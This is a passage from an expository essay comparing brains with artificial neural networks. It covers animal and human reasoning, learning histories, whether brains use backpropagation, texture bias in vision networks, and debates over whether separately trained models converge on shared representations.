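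Levin finds much of this convincing but doubts that it works for machines. Polger and Shapiro say that we can't assume a machine with a mind like ours would have parts relevantly different from a brain's. She replies that if silicon circuits can count as relevantly similar to nerve cells, the standard of similarity is so loose that the machine still looks like a case of multiple realization. Rosenberg (2001) defends the older view and argues that natural selection makes multiple realization ubiquitous.

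Bechtel and Mundale's warning about uneven detail also applies to networks. Saying that a person and a network can both count describes their behaviour broadly, while saying that one has synapses and the other has weights describes their mechanisms in detail. Their behaviour also differs when described in more detail. GPT-4 was much better at counting to 30 than to 29, which is not true of a person counting carefully.

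### Degree or kind in animal minds

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind, although he called the difference "enormous". Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, accept that human minds evolved in small steps but argue that they now work differently from all others. Many animals can use relations they perceive, such as one object looking like another. Penn and colleagues think only humans can reason about relations between relations. Pre-school children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, even though the two homes look nothing alike.

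Some experiments seem to show that animals can do this too. In one test, an animal that sees a pair of identical objects, AA, has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If it sees a mixed pair, it has to choose another mixed pair. Apes have passed this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger groups of objects. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any concept of sameness, by choosing the group that has as much variety as the one it was shown.

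*Entropy* is one measure of variety. If all the pictures in a group are different, its entropy is the number of times you would have to double 1 to reach the number of pictures. Sixteen different pictures have an entropy of 4, and two have an entropy of 1. Identical pictures always have an entropy of 0. An animal that relies on variety should find "different" harder to recognise in a small group, because 1 is closer to 0 than 4 is, but should find "same" equally easy in small and large groups.

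In 2001 Joël Fagot and colleagues gave the test to two baboons and two people. Both species learned it with 16 pictures. When the sample shrank to 2 pictures, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the pictures were the same, but no better than chance when they were different, as the variety explanation predicts.

The result is good evidence that baboons and people use different procedures, although it comes from only two baboons. Variety affects people's answers too, but most people treat any variety as "different". The experiment doesn't rule out that enough experience would close the gap. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, points out that nobody yet knows which experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals given the same experiences might get further. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking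 symbols for granted?*, accepts that animals don't reason about relations as humans do, but asks whether the difference comes from external systems of symbols.

Penn and colleagues think the ability to keep a role, such as "lover", separate from whoever fills it is unlikely to have come from brain size alone. They infer this from LISA, a computer model of analogical reasoning that Holyoak had helped to build, which needed special machinery to do it. This is weak evidence, because a brain may not have the same difficulties as one model.

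Other commentators questioned the gap itself. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, argues that the gap looks like a break only because our closest relatives have died out. According to Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, most of the published replies were hostile, and several cited dolphins and birds as counterexamples. Penn and colleagues grant in a note that all biological differences are ultimately matters of degree. They use "discontinuity" to mean a large gap between what humans and other living species can do.

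Whoever is right, the dispute is a good model for arguments about networks. Penn and colleagues named a specific ability and looked for a version of the test in which two procedures would give different results, rather than taking a passed test as proof of the ability. Their critics then asked whether the right experience would remove the difference.

### Griffiths on human limitations

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) compares people with machines rather than with animals, and places the difference at the computational level. He argues that human intelligence gets its character from three limits that machines need not share.

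People live for less than a million hours, and they could not have survived if they had needed thousands of examples to recognise a dangerous animal such as a tiger. Human learners therefore need strong *inductive biases*, which are the factors other than data that steer a learner towards a conclusion. GPT-3, by contrast, learned from more than 400 billion tokens, about as many words as a person could say by talking non-stop for 5,000 years.

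People also have limited computation, since each has one brain of fixed capacity. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the shortest route in a huge table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and use intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. Griffiths argues that such goals help people cope with limited computation and that intelligence itself doesn't require them.

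Human communication is limited because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths traces teaching, language and scientific journals to this limit. But engineers can copy what one neural network has learned into another.

Griffiths concludes that the problems people face are a small subset of those that machines can face, and that a machine without the three limits may have "a different flavor of intelligence". He acknowledges that the limits can't explain what separates people from other animals, because all vertebrates share them.

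The limit on time separates people from language models less than the example of GPT-3 suggests. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* reports research by Eghbal Hosseini, then a doctoral student at MIT, in which language models became proficient after about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 10. Griffiths also suggests that evolution gave people something like training on a larger data set. If so, the brain has learned from more than one lifetime's experience.

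Machines have limited computation too, because chips and electricity cost money and users don't want to wait. Many language models write out intermediate steps, which looks like the human habit of dividing a problem into parts. The models may do this because their computation is limited, or because they learned from people who do it.

Human minds and AI systems differ most clearly in their limits on communication, because a trained AI system can be copied and a brain can't. But a language model learns from text, which people developed because they couldn't copy their thoughts directly, so it may pick up habits it would never have needed otherwise.

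Even if all three premises hold, a machine without human limits could still work like a person, because removing a limit makes more solutions possible without ruling out the human one. Griffiths claims only that we might expect such machines to lack some human traits, and he expects a machine under the same limits to be more like us. His example is a space probe that must act on its own with little power and a slow link to Earth.

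### A working definition

Two systems differ in kind if the difference between them remains when scale and data change, and if it helps explain how they work. The changes have to include reductions, because some of the differences that Griffiths describes might disappear if a machine had *less* data or computation. A chess novice and a master don't differ in kind, because practice removes the difference. Two corkscrews of different colours don't either, because colour doesn't affect how they work.

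Whether a difference matters also depends on what someone wants to explain. The child and the calculator differ in kind when explaining why children forget to carry, but not when explaining why 36 and 59 make 95. Researchers can test whether a difference persists in a trained network by changing its training data.

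## How the brain's history of trial and feedback differs from a network's

Nobody designed the brain either, so calling networks "grown" doesn't distinguish them from brains. Natural selection shaped the brain's general plan over hundreds of millions of years, and experience adjusts its connections throughout life. Anyone who wants to distinguish the two has to show that they grew under different conditions and that the differences affect how the finished systems work.

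### Blind fitting

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) make a strong case in *Direct-fit to nature* that evolution, learning in brains and training in networks are all the same kind of process, which they call *direct fit*. In direct fit, very many adjustable parts change over very many trials until the result suits its surroundings, without the process working out the rules behind those surroundings. Fish, for example, became well shaped for swimming without understanding how water flows.

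Hasson and colleagues compare evolution with learning part by part. Evolution needs many varied offspring, just as learning needs many varied examples. Genes preserve what worked in earlier generations, as connections preserve what worked in earlier experience. Natural selection corresponds to the network's training objective.

The researchers illustrate the idea with a small network that takes a number and estimates the height of a wave at that point. The network had about 180,000 weights and learned from 10,000 points between −5 and 5. It was accurate on new points in that range, but its answers no longer followed the wave when tested outside it, up to 15 in either direction. A formula for the wave would have been right everywhere. The researchers then made up a curve that followed the wave in the middle and wandered at random on both sides. The same network fitted this curve too when trained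 on the whole range, while the formula would have failed outside the middle.

*Interpolation* means filling in between known cases, and *extrapolation* means going beyond them. Hasson and colleagues think that most of the world resembles the wandering curve more than the wave, so an animal does better with wide experience and interpolation than with a neat rule. The brain has plenty of connections to adjust, about 300 million in each cubic millimetre of cortex by their estimate.

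The wave experiment shows what one network does and is not evidence about brains. Hasson and colleagues also say that if a network does pick up a rule, the rule is a by-product of the data and the network doesn't use it to extrapolate. Nanda's network for addition on a clock fits this claim only partly. It used a general rule, since its accuracy collapsed when its circles were removed, but it was tested only on numbers that had appeared in training.

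Direct fit is also a very broad category. It includes both natural selection, which keeps or discards whole organisms, and gradient descent, which calculates a change for every weight. The evolved skull and the trained skull both came from blind processes but were organised very differently inside. Hasson and colleagues accept that brains and networks differ in their circuits, learning rules and objectives. They also accept that people can reason explicitly, and they leave that ability for future research to explain.

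### One way of learning for many tasks

In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) looks for similarities between brains and networks in the general structure of learning, and sets aside whether brains contain anything like a particular network. Associationism is the old theory that minds learn by gradually adjusting the links between things, as Pavlov's dog came to connect a bell with food. Its critics thought the theory was much too weak to explain language or reasoning.

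Rothschild replies that AI systems for very different tasks now learn through a similar process of small corrections in response to errors. Engineers needed ingenuity to find something to correct the systems with. For text, the next word serves as the correct answer. For pictures, engineers add a known amount of random noise to a photograph and train a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears.

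A board game is harder because the result comes only at the end. One solution is to train a network to predict its chance of winning. If it predicts 50% in one position and 70% a few moves later, training moves the earlier estimate towards 70%, so the network can learn from a position long before the game ends.

Brains may do something similar, since each moment of experience can correct a prediction made just before it. Rothschild cites theories of perception as prediction and research on dopamine in support, but he asks only what we would learn about people if AI systems turned out to be good models of human learning. He leaves it to experiments to establish whether they are. He also points out that the successful systems depend on particular architectures, and that brains could learn the same way and still have inborn biases about number, space or other people. The success of AI removes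 an old reason for thinking that brains couldn't learn by gradual correction, but showing that they do requires separate evidence.

### What a genome can pass on

Many animals have little time to learn. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) gives the examples of colts that walk within hours of birth and spiders that are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. When a mother of one species raises pups of another, the pups grow up to dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from her.

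Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. But the genome is too small to list the connections in a human brain. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most about a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections. To say where one connection leads means picking one neuron out of 100 billion, which takes 37 binary digits. The full list would need 3.7 million billion digits, roughly half a million times what the genome can hold. (Zador rounds this up to at least a million.)

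The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Nine binary digits are enough to identify any one of its neurons, so a list of all the connections would fit in about 8 kilobytes, and worms of the same strain have largely the same wiring. A human genome has to contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of its connections. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size.

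Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. The genome often encodes a framework that experience fills in. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, using cells that each respond to a particular place. They inherit the tendency to form such maps, but each map depends on where the rat has been.

Engineers who adapt a finished network to a new task usually start from all or most of its weights. Even Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, has 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. A network can therefore start with far more detail from another network than a child can inherit from its parents. Zador suspects that the genome's limited capacity is useful because it leaves room only for general rules, which may suit many tasks. In support, he notes that the parts of the cortex for sight and hearing have similar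 wiring, and that the human genome could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. This evidence is suggestive, but a larger genome need not contain more instructions for the brain.

Over many generations, evolution set the rules for how a brain grows, and learning adjusts the result within one lifetime. A network that starts from random weights gets everything from training except what its architecture supplies. Zador says that calling this training "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate as calling it learning.

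He also wrote in 2019 that networks could not approach a four-year-old's command of language. Language models have since surpassed it without anything like a genome, so fluent language doesn't require the genomic bottleneck. The bottleneck may still help explain how children learn language from so little exposure to it.

### Words, bodies and electricity

Hasson and colleagues cite an estimate that a child hears several million words a year. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words if a token is three-quarters of a word. A child who hears 10 million words a year, or 100 million by the age of 10, would need more than a million years to hear that many.

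Language models train on far more words than a child hears, but much of that text may go towards knowledge of law, chemistry or programming that no child has. Hosseini's finding that models become proficient after about 100 million words suggests that the basics of a language can be learned from far less text. The child's genes can't make up the difference by storing its ancestors' experience, because a gigabyte of genome is too small to hold the sentences they heard.

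There is a similar mismatch in labelled examples. Zador mentions a system trained to answer questions about pictures using more than 10 million question-answer pairs. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to ask that many. But counting words or labels leaves out most of what children take in. Hasson and colleagues estimate that in a year a person may see thousands of examples of many everyday categories, each from thousands of angles.

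Children also affect what they see. A child who wants to know what is behind a cup can pick it up, while a network trained on photographs receives only the ones it is given. Children's bodies also give them constant feedback, so a child learning to walk finds out at once whether a step worked. Skills build on one another, from standing to walking to running. Other people correct children too, for example by naming objects. Hasson and colleagues think that networks with bodies and social interaction would be closer to brains. Today's language models do learn partly by acting, since developers also train them by reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing and running programs. But their weights usually stay fixed once they are in use, whereas a brain's connections keep changing.

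The two histories also use very different amounts of energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) estimates that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 370 times as much. The comparison leaves out the energy that went into evolution, and developers need to train the model only once, however many people then use it.

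In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern backpropagation, links a system's energy use to whether its learning can be copied. A digital computer uses power to make every chip give exactly the same results, so the same weights work on any suitable machine. A brain saves power by relying on the particular behavior of its own cells, much as Thompson's circuit depended on its particular chip. A brain's connection strengths would therefore be useless in another brain, and what it has learned dies with it. Hinton calls this *mortal computation*.

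In later lectures he has added that identical copies of a network can train on different material at the same time and then combine the changes to their weights, so each copy learns from all of the material. This helps explain how a model can train on trillions of words in a few months. It doesn't show that the resulting model works unlike a brain, because a single machine could in principle do the same training, given enough time.

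### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, draws a stronger conclusion in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He describes training on internet text as a crude substitute for evolution that gives a model a useful starting point, much as DNA does for an animal. But a newborn zebra can soon run because natural selection prepared its brain, whereas a language model gets its starting point from what people have written. Karpathy calls such models "ghosts" and thinks they may be to animals roughly what aeroplanes are to birds. He leaves open whether further training will make them more like animals.

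He was responding to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who had criticised language models in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that September. Sutton objects that these models learn to imitate what people would say, whereas an intelligent system should learn from what happens after it acts. Rothschild quotes him as saying "Squirrels don't go to school", because he doubts that animals ever learn from correct answers supplied by someone else.

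Sutton and Karpathy agree that language models have an unnatural history, but Sutton sees an animal's history as mainly experience within its lifetime, while Karpathy sees it as mainly preparation before birth. Zador's examples support Karpathy's view of newborn animals, though a squirrel still has to learn where the food is in its own wood. Rothschild agrees with Sutton that nature provides no labelled examples, but replies that a brain can make its own by predicting what comes next and then checking the prediction.

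### Why backpropagation is hard for nerve cells

A brain learns by changing its *synapses*, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which synapses to change, and backpropagation solves it for artificial networks.

The network with two weights, 2 and 3, shows why neurons might struggle to do the same. It turns an input of 5 into 10 and then into 30. Suppose the right answer is 36. Raising the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the middle value and 1.5 to the output, because the second weight triples the change. If the second weight were −3, the same adjustment would lower the output and make the error worse. The right change to the first weight therefore depends on the second. A computer can look up the second weight, but a neuron has no known way to read the strength of a synapse further along.

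Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* describes this *weight transport* problem and a timing problem. Backpropagation produces an answer in one phase and sends corrections back in another, while neurons signal all the time. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, thought it unlikely that the brain uses backpropagation. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he called most neural networks of the time "unrealistic in important respects".

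Researchers have since found several ways to get similar results with fewer unrealistic assumptions:

- In *feedback alignment*, corrections travel back through fixed random weights, so nothing has to look up the real ones. The forward weights gradually come to match the random ones well enough for the network to learn, but in large, deep networks this takes much more data than backpropagation.
- In *equilibrium propagation*, neurons influence one another in both directions until their activity settles. A nudge towards the right answer makes it settle again, and the difference between the two states shows how to change the weights.
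- In *predictive coding*, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. The corrections can come very close to those of backpropagation, but the layers have to go back and forth many times, perhaps too many for an animal in danger.

*Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), by Lillicrap, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues, argues that the cortex might approximate backpropagation without copying it exactly. The cortex has many connections that run back from later areas to earlier ones. These could change the activity of earlier neurons, and the size of the change could determine how each neuron adjusts its synapses.

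All these proposals show that a brain could assign credit in roughly this way, but when Quanta Magazine published its article in 2021, there was little direct evidence that any brain did.

### Error signals in mouse cortex

Neuroscientists don't normally know what a particular neuron should be doing, so they can't recognise a correction meant for it. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deciding what certain neurons should do. Each mouse watched a striped pattern on a screen, and two groups of four or five neurons in its cortex controlled the pattern's angle. Activity in the helpful group turned the pattern towards an angle that earned a reward, and activity in the unhelpful group turned it away. All six mice improved over about two weeks, mostly because the unhelpful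 neurons became less active.

If the brain sent every neuron the same signal, such as one indicating success, both groups of neurons would respond in the same way. Backpropagation would send each neuron a different signal, depending on how that neuron affects the result.

Neurons of this type have a tall trunk with branches at the top, far from the cell body. In some theories, ordinary signals arrive near the cell body and corrections arrive at the top. Francioni and colleagues recorded from both places and checked whether the upper part was more or less active than the cell body's activity would predict. When the pattern was turning towards the target, the upper part was relatively more active in helpful neurons and relatively less active in unhelpful ones. When the pattern was turning away, the reverse was true. In other mice, the researchers used light to switch on cells that inhibit the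 upper branches. This removed the difference between helpful and unhelpful neurons and impaired learning.

Francioni and colleagues describe this as the first biological evidence of teaching signals tailored to individual neurons. Their study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, according to MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026). The signals were faint. Just before the end of a trial, a computer could use them to tell successes from failures 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The light also made the neurons less active overall, which may have contributed to the failure to learn.

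The signals only partly match backpropagation. They followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, while standard backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from, or whether they change synapses or only affect the neurons' activity at that moment. The experiment also didn't trace a correction back through several layers, which is the main thing backpropagation does.

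Another possibility is that the brain has separate neurons for signaling errors. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) simulates this. Learning still worked well when the other neurons varied, but it failed easily when the error neurons varied enough to turn a signal for "more" into one for "less". Experimenters can test the model's prediction that noise in the upper layers of the cortex, where the model places error neurons, should disrupt learning much more than the same noise in a deeper layer. The paper also argues that theories based on branches are not yet well tested as accounts of how several cortical areas learn together.

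Crick's doubts about exact backpropagation still stand, but the mouse experiment weakens the broader claim that brains have nothing like backpropagation's individual corrections. Even if brains and networks turn out to learn by different rules, the finished systems might still be similar, because different rules can lead to similar solutions.

### Whether a different history makes a different product

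A network's skill at recognising faces may depend on how many it was trained on. FaceNet, a system from 2015, learned from 200 million pictures of 8 million people and became better than humans at telling strangers apart. A person knows about 5,000 faces. Hasson and colleagues expect that the same network would perform more like a person if it were trained on a few million pictures of 5,000 faces.

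In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested object recognition with pictures in which shape and texture pointed to different answers, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, did so 22% of the time. It had learned from ordinary photographs, in which a patch of fur or skin is often enough to identify an animal.

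The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue but left the outlines intact. The same kind of network, trained on these pictures, chose the shape 81% of the time. Using a much larger network and far more training images also helped. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported 87% for such a network in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*.

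Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tried a more natural change in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*. Newborn babies see a blurred world with little contrast and weak colour, and their sight takes years to mature. The researchers combined decades of measurements and altered the training images to match, so that a network began with something like a newborn's view and ended with an adult's. This helps, probably because blur removes fine texture and leaves large outlines.

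The networks relied on shape more than any others the researchers knew of. They were also better at recognising abstract shapes against a busy background and harder to mislead with distorted images. On these measures they outperformed much larger models trained on far more data.

Texture bias came from the training images, and different images removed most of it, so it was not a difference in kind. The networks trained on the new images still learned by backpropagation and had no body or ancestors, so those differences from a child cannot explain why the earlier networks relied on texture. The result supports the claim that history matters, since similar networks acquired different biases depending on their training images.

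A network can develop a human-like habit without a human-like history. Training on repainted photographs, which no infant grows up with, also led a network to prefer shape. This preference doesn't show that the networks recognise shapes the way people do. The other differences need similar experiments, such as ones with networks that grow from a gigabyte of wiring rules, or that learn to see by moving around and picking things up.

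## Whether separately trained systems arrive at the same representations

Training on repainted photographs gave a network a humanlike preference for shape, even though the network didn't have a human's history. Some researchers make a much broader claim, called *universality*, that all sufficiently capable systems arrive at the same representations of the world, whatever their materials, training data or goals. If they are right, a network's unusual history matters less as the network improves, and its representations don't differ in kind from a brain's.

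### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, a model of which events tend to occur together. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. Huh and colleagues compare photographs and sentences to the shadows, and think that networks are recovering more and more of the world that produces them.

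They expect this partly because the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer ways there are to do them all. A network that only has to tell ripe bananas from ripe tomatoes can go by colour. If it also has to recognise green bananas, yellow tomatoes and pencil drawings of both, colour is no longer enough, and any network that succeeds has to use something like shape. Predicting text from the whole internet involves so many tasks that few ways of representing the world may work for all of them.

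Network size also affects whether representations match. A small network may be unable to represent the best solution, so two small networks can end up with different approximations of it. Two large networks can both reach the best solution, even if their architectures differ.

But a large network can fit the same data in more ways than a small one, including needlessly complicated ones. Huh and colleagues therefore add that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks. Weight decay contributes to this preference, but they cite evidence that networks tend to find simple solutions even without such techniques.

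The argument about size assumes that there is one best solution. Braun and colleagues found many hidden arrangements with the same lowest error, so convergence depends heavily on the preference for simplicity. That preference didn't make the network trained on the skull picture orderly, but that network had only one picture to learn, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that have to do many things well.

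Huh and colleagues also prove that certain networks would converge in an idealised world. These networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. The best possible network of this type gives each pair a similarity equal, apart from a constant, to the logarithm of how many times more often the pair occurs together than it would by chance. Suppose forks and knives each appear in 10% of scenes. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of scenes. If they actually appear together in 8%, that is 8 times as often as chance, so their similarity would be 3 (the base-2 logarithm of 8), apart from the constant.

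A camera that recorded every fork and knife would produce the same counts as a writer who mentioned every one, so a network trained on the photographs would end up with the same similarities as one trained on the text. The proof fails if the writer leaves out the knives, because the two records then contain different information. Huh and colleagues accept this limit, noting that a photograph can't easily express a belief in free speech and that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. For colours, at least, the idea works roughly as they expected. Similarities based on which colours occur together in photographs and similarities learned from text both came close to the similarities people perceive.

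### Pictures and captions

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on a range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision network treated as most similar to it, and the ten other captions that a language model treated as most similar to its caption. The score is the share of those ten pictures whose own captions were among the ten captions. Better language models generally scored higher, although they had been trained only on text.

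The scores reached only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so the agreement isn't a coincidence. But Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

Several groups re-examined these measurements in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. On measures that compare the overall layout of all the items, networks with more units per layer score higher by chance. Networks with more layers also offer more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best pair's score by chance, and researchers usually report the best pair.

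Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures. After they corrected for chance, the trend towards a shared overall layout largely disappeared. The overlap in near neighbours still rose with language ability, but the networks matched only in which items were close, not in how close they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a similar result for 204 pairs of models. When distances had to match very closely, little alignment remained, and larger models were no longer clearly more aligned.

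Agreement about neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, a vision network's nearest neighbour may be a car at the same angle, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million, and the score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so agreement on fine detail was possible.

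When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the score between vision and language held steady as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore seem to have similar broad categories but arrange the details differently. Information missing from the captions explains only part of this difference. Longer captions increased the similarity, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, even though the longest captions had about 500.

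Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models did not come closer to vision networks as they improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to poor captions. With careful descriptions written by people, models with better general knowledge again aligned more closely with vision, with a correlation of 0.66 across 21 language models. Skill at mathematical problems did not correlate with alignment. The highest alignment scores between vision and language models were just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs, so their result doesn't show agreement on fine detail.

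Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the mismatch comes from the data and will therefore persist however large the models become. They link it to mistakes that vision-language models make on tasks people find simple.

### What networks share with brains

Comparing vision models with language models is a hard test of whether separately trained networks learn the same representations, because pictures and captions carry different information. Networks that all learn from pictures have more similar representations, and some of what they share also appears in human brains.

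In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 *dimensions*, or independent ways a network's activity varies from picture to picture. One dimension might separate pictures of food from pictures of people. One set of 20 trained networks differed only in their random starting weights, a second set of 19 had different architectures, and a third set of 9 had been trained on different tasks, such as naming objects, working out how far a picture had been rotated or solving jigsaw puzzles. A dimension scored high on universality if the activity of the other networks in its set predicted it well. They then tried to predict each dimension from brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 pictures.

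Most dimensions were specific to one network, and brain activity predicted them poorly. A small number appeared in nearly every network, and these were by far the easiest to predict from brain activity. Almost none of the dimensions that closely matched the brain were limited to networks with a particular architecture or task. When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most universal dimensions of each network, its overall similarity to the brain increased slightly.

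Part of this pattern arises because universal dimensions tend to account for most of a network's activity. Controlling for that lowered the correlation between universality and similarity to the brain from 0.61–0.68 to 0.29–0.40. Untrained networks with random weights also shared dimensions, but these resembled the brain much less and reflected simple features such as light and dark areas. The similarity between trained networks and brains is therefore partly a result of training.

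*Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared individual examples instead of dimensions, selecting some on which networks agreed with one another and others on which they disagreed. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) reports that networks also diverged from human brains on the examples where they disagreed most with one another. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that good networks resemble brains because both have converged on the same representations. A less ambitious explanation is that some pictures and sentences have obvious features that any system trained on human material would pick up.

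In a much larger study, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 594 vision networks and 36 language models with brain scans of people looking at pictures. Models that performed better tended to be more like the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision networks. The researchers call this convergent evolution, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals, which evolved separately. In the networks they followed through training, likeness to the brain rose before performance did, but this order doesn't prove that one caused the other.

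The correlation of 0.89 that Shen and colleagues report may be inflated. The score they used rises with the width of a network, as Gröger and colleagues had found, and more capable language models are often wider. In the comparison of pictures and captions, correcting for width and depth reduced the correlation between a score of this kind and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For vision, Shen and colleagues report that likeness to the brain kept rising among the best networks, but Linsley and colleagues, using other benchmarks, found that it levelled off or fell.

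### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) accept that networks and brains share representations but explain the similarity differently. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people, but it can't see red. An animal's Umwelt depends on its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply. Bosch and colleagues say a network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its architecture, training data and objective.

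Bosch and colleagues argue that systems align where these constraints overlap and differ where they don't, so no single representation is best for all of them. Sharp vision takes time and energy, for example, so an animal that has to notice a charging predator may do better with faster, blurrier vision. They allow that all animals may share a few representations, such as that of a solid obstacle, which sight, touch and echolocation can all detect. But they attribute this to overlapping needs, not to a general tendency towards one true model of the world. Koepke and colleagues use the same term, describing vision and language models as having overlapping Umwelten.

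Bosch and colleagues also note that the networks in these studies all share a "human-centric Umwelt". People took the photographs, wrote the text and chose the categories, and many architectures borrow features from human vision. Chen and Bonner varied the architecture and the task, but their main results came from networks trained on similar photographs. The similarity they found may therefore be typical of systems trained on human material rather than of capable systems in general.

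*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) is consistent with both this reading and the Platonic one. Vision models with more universal dimensions better predicted people's judgements of which objects are alike, with a correlation of 0.76. Further training to match human behaviour made models more universal. Huh and colleagues could argue that people and good models have both found the best representation, while Bosch and colleagues could argue that the models were already clustered around human vision, so moving a model closer to people also moves it closer to the other models.

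The disagreement matters for research on the brain. Doerig and colleagues recommend varying a network's data, goals and architecture, but researchers would learn little about the brain this way if all capable networks ended up with the same representations. Still, the Umwelt hypothesis gives only limited support to the claim that networks differ in kind from minds, because a network trained on human photographs for human purposes shares some of our constraints and so should share some of our representations.

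### Error or adaptation

The two hypotheses differ most over the dimensions that networks don't share. If one representation is best, a dimension found in only one network is a mistake or a sign of incomplete learning. Huh and colleagues, adapting Tolstoy, write that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". Bosch and colleagues reply that an unshared dimension may be a useful adaptation. For example, the mantis shrimp has sixteen types of light receptor while people have three, and people who learn to read develop a brain region for written words.

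The animal examples are convincing, because a bee's ultraviolet vision is not a failed attempt at human sight, but they don't show that unshared dimensions in networks are adaptations. Bosch and colleagues count differences between networks with different starting weights as evidence for their view, but such networks can have exactly the same architecture, data and goal. Chen and Bonner's set of 20 networks had all three in common, and most of their dimensions were still unshared, which different constraints can't explain.

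Chen and Bonner suggest that some of these dimensions may be left over from the random starting weights, while others may be strategies that individual networks learned. The dimensions therefore needn't be errors. Since hidden activity can vary without affecting a network's error on its task, many unshared dimensions may be accidents. An unshared dimension would be a better candidate for an adaptation if it appeared in every network trained under the same constraints, and if removing it made those networks worse at their own task.

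### What a shared pattern represents

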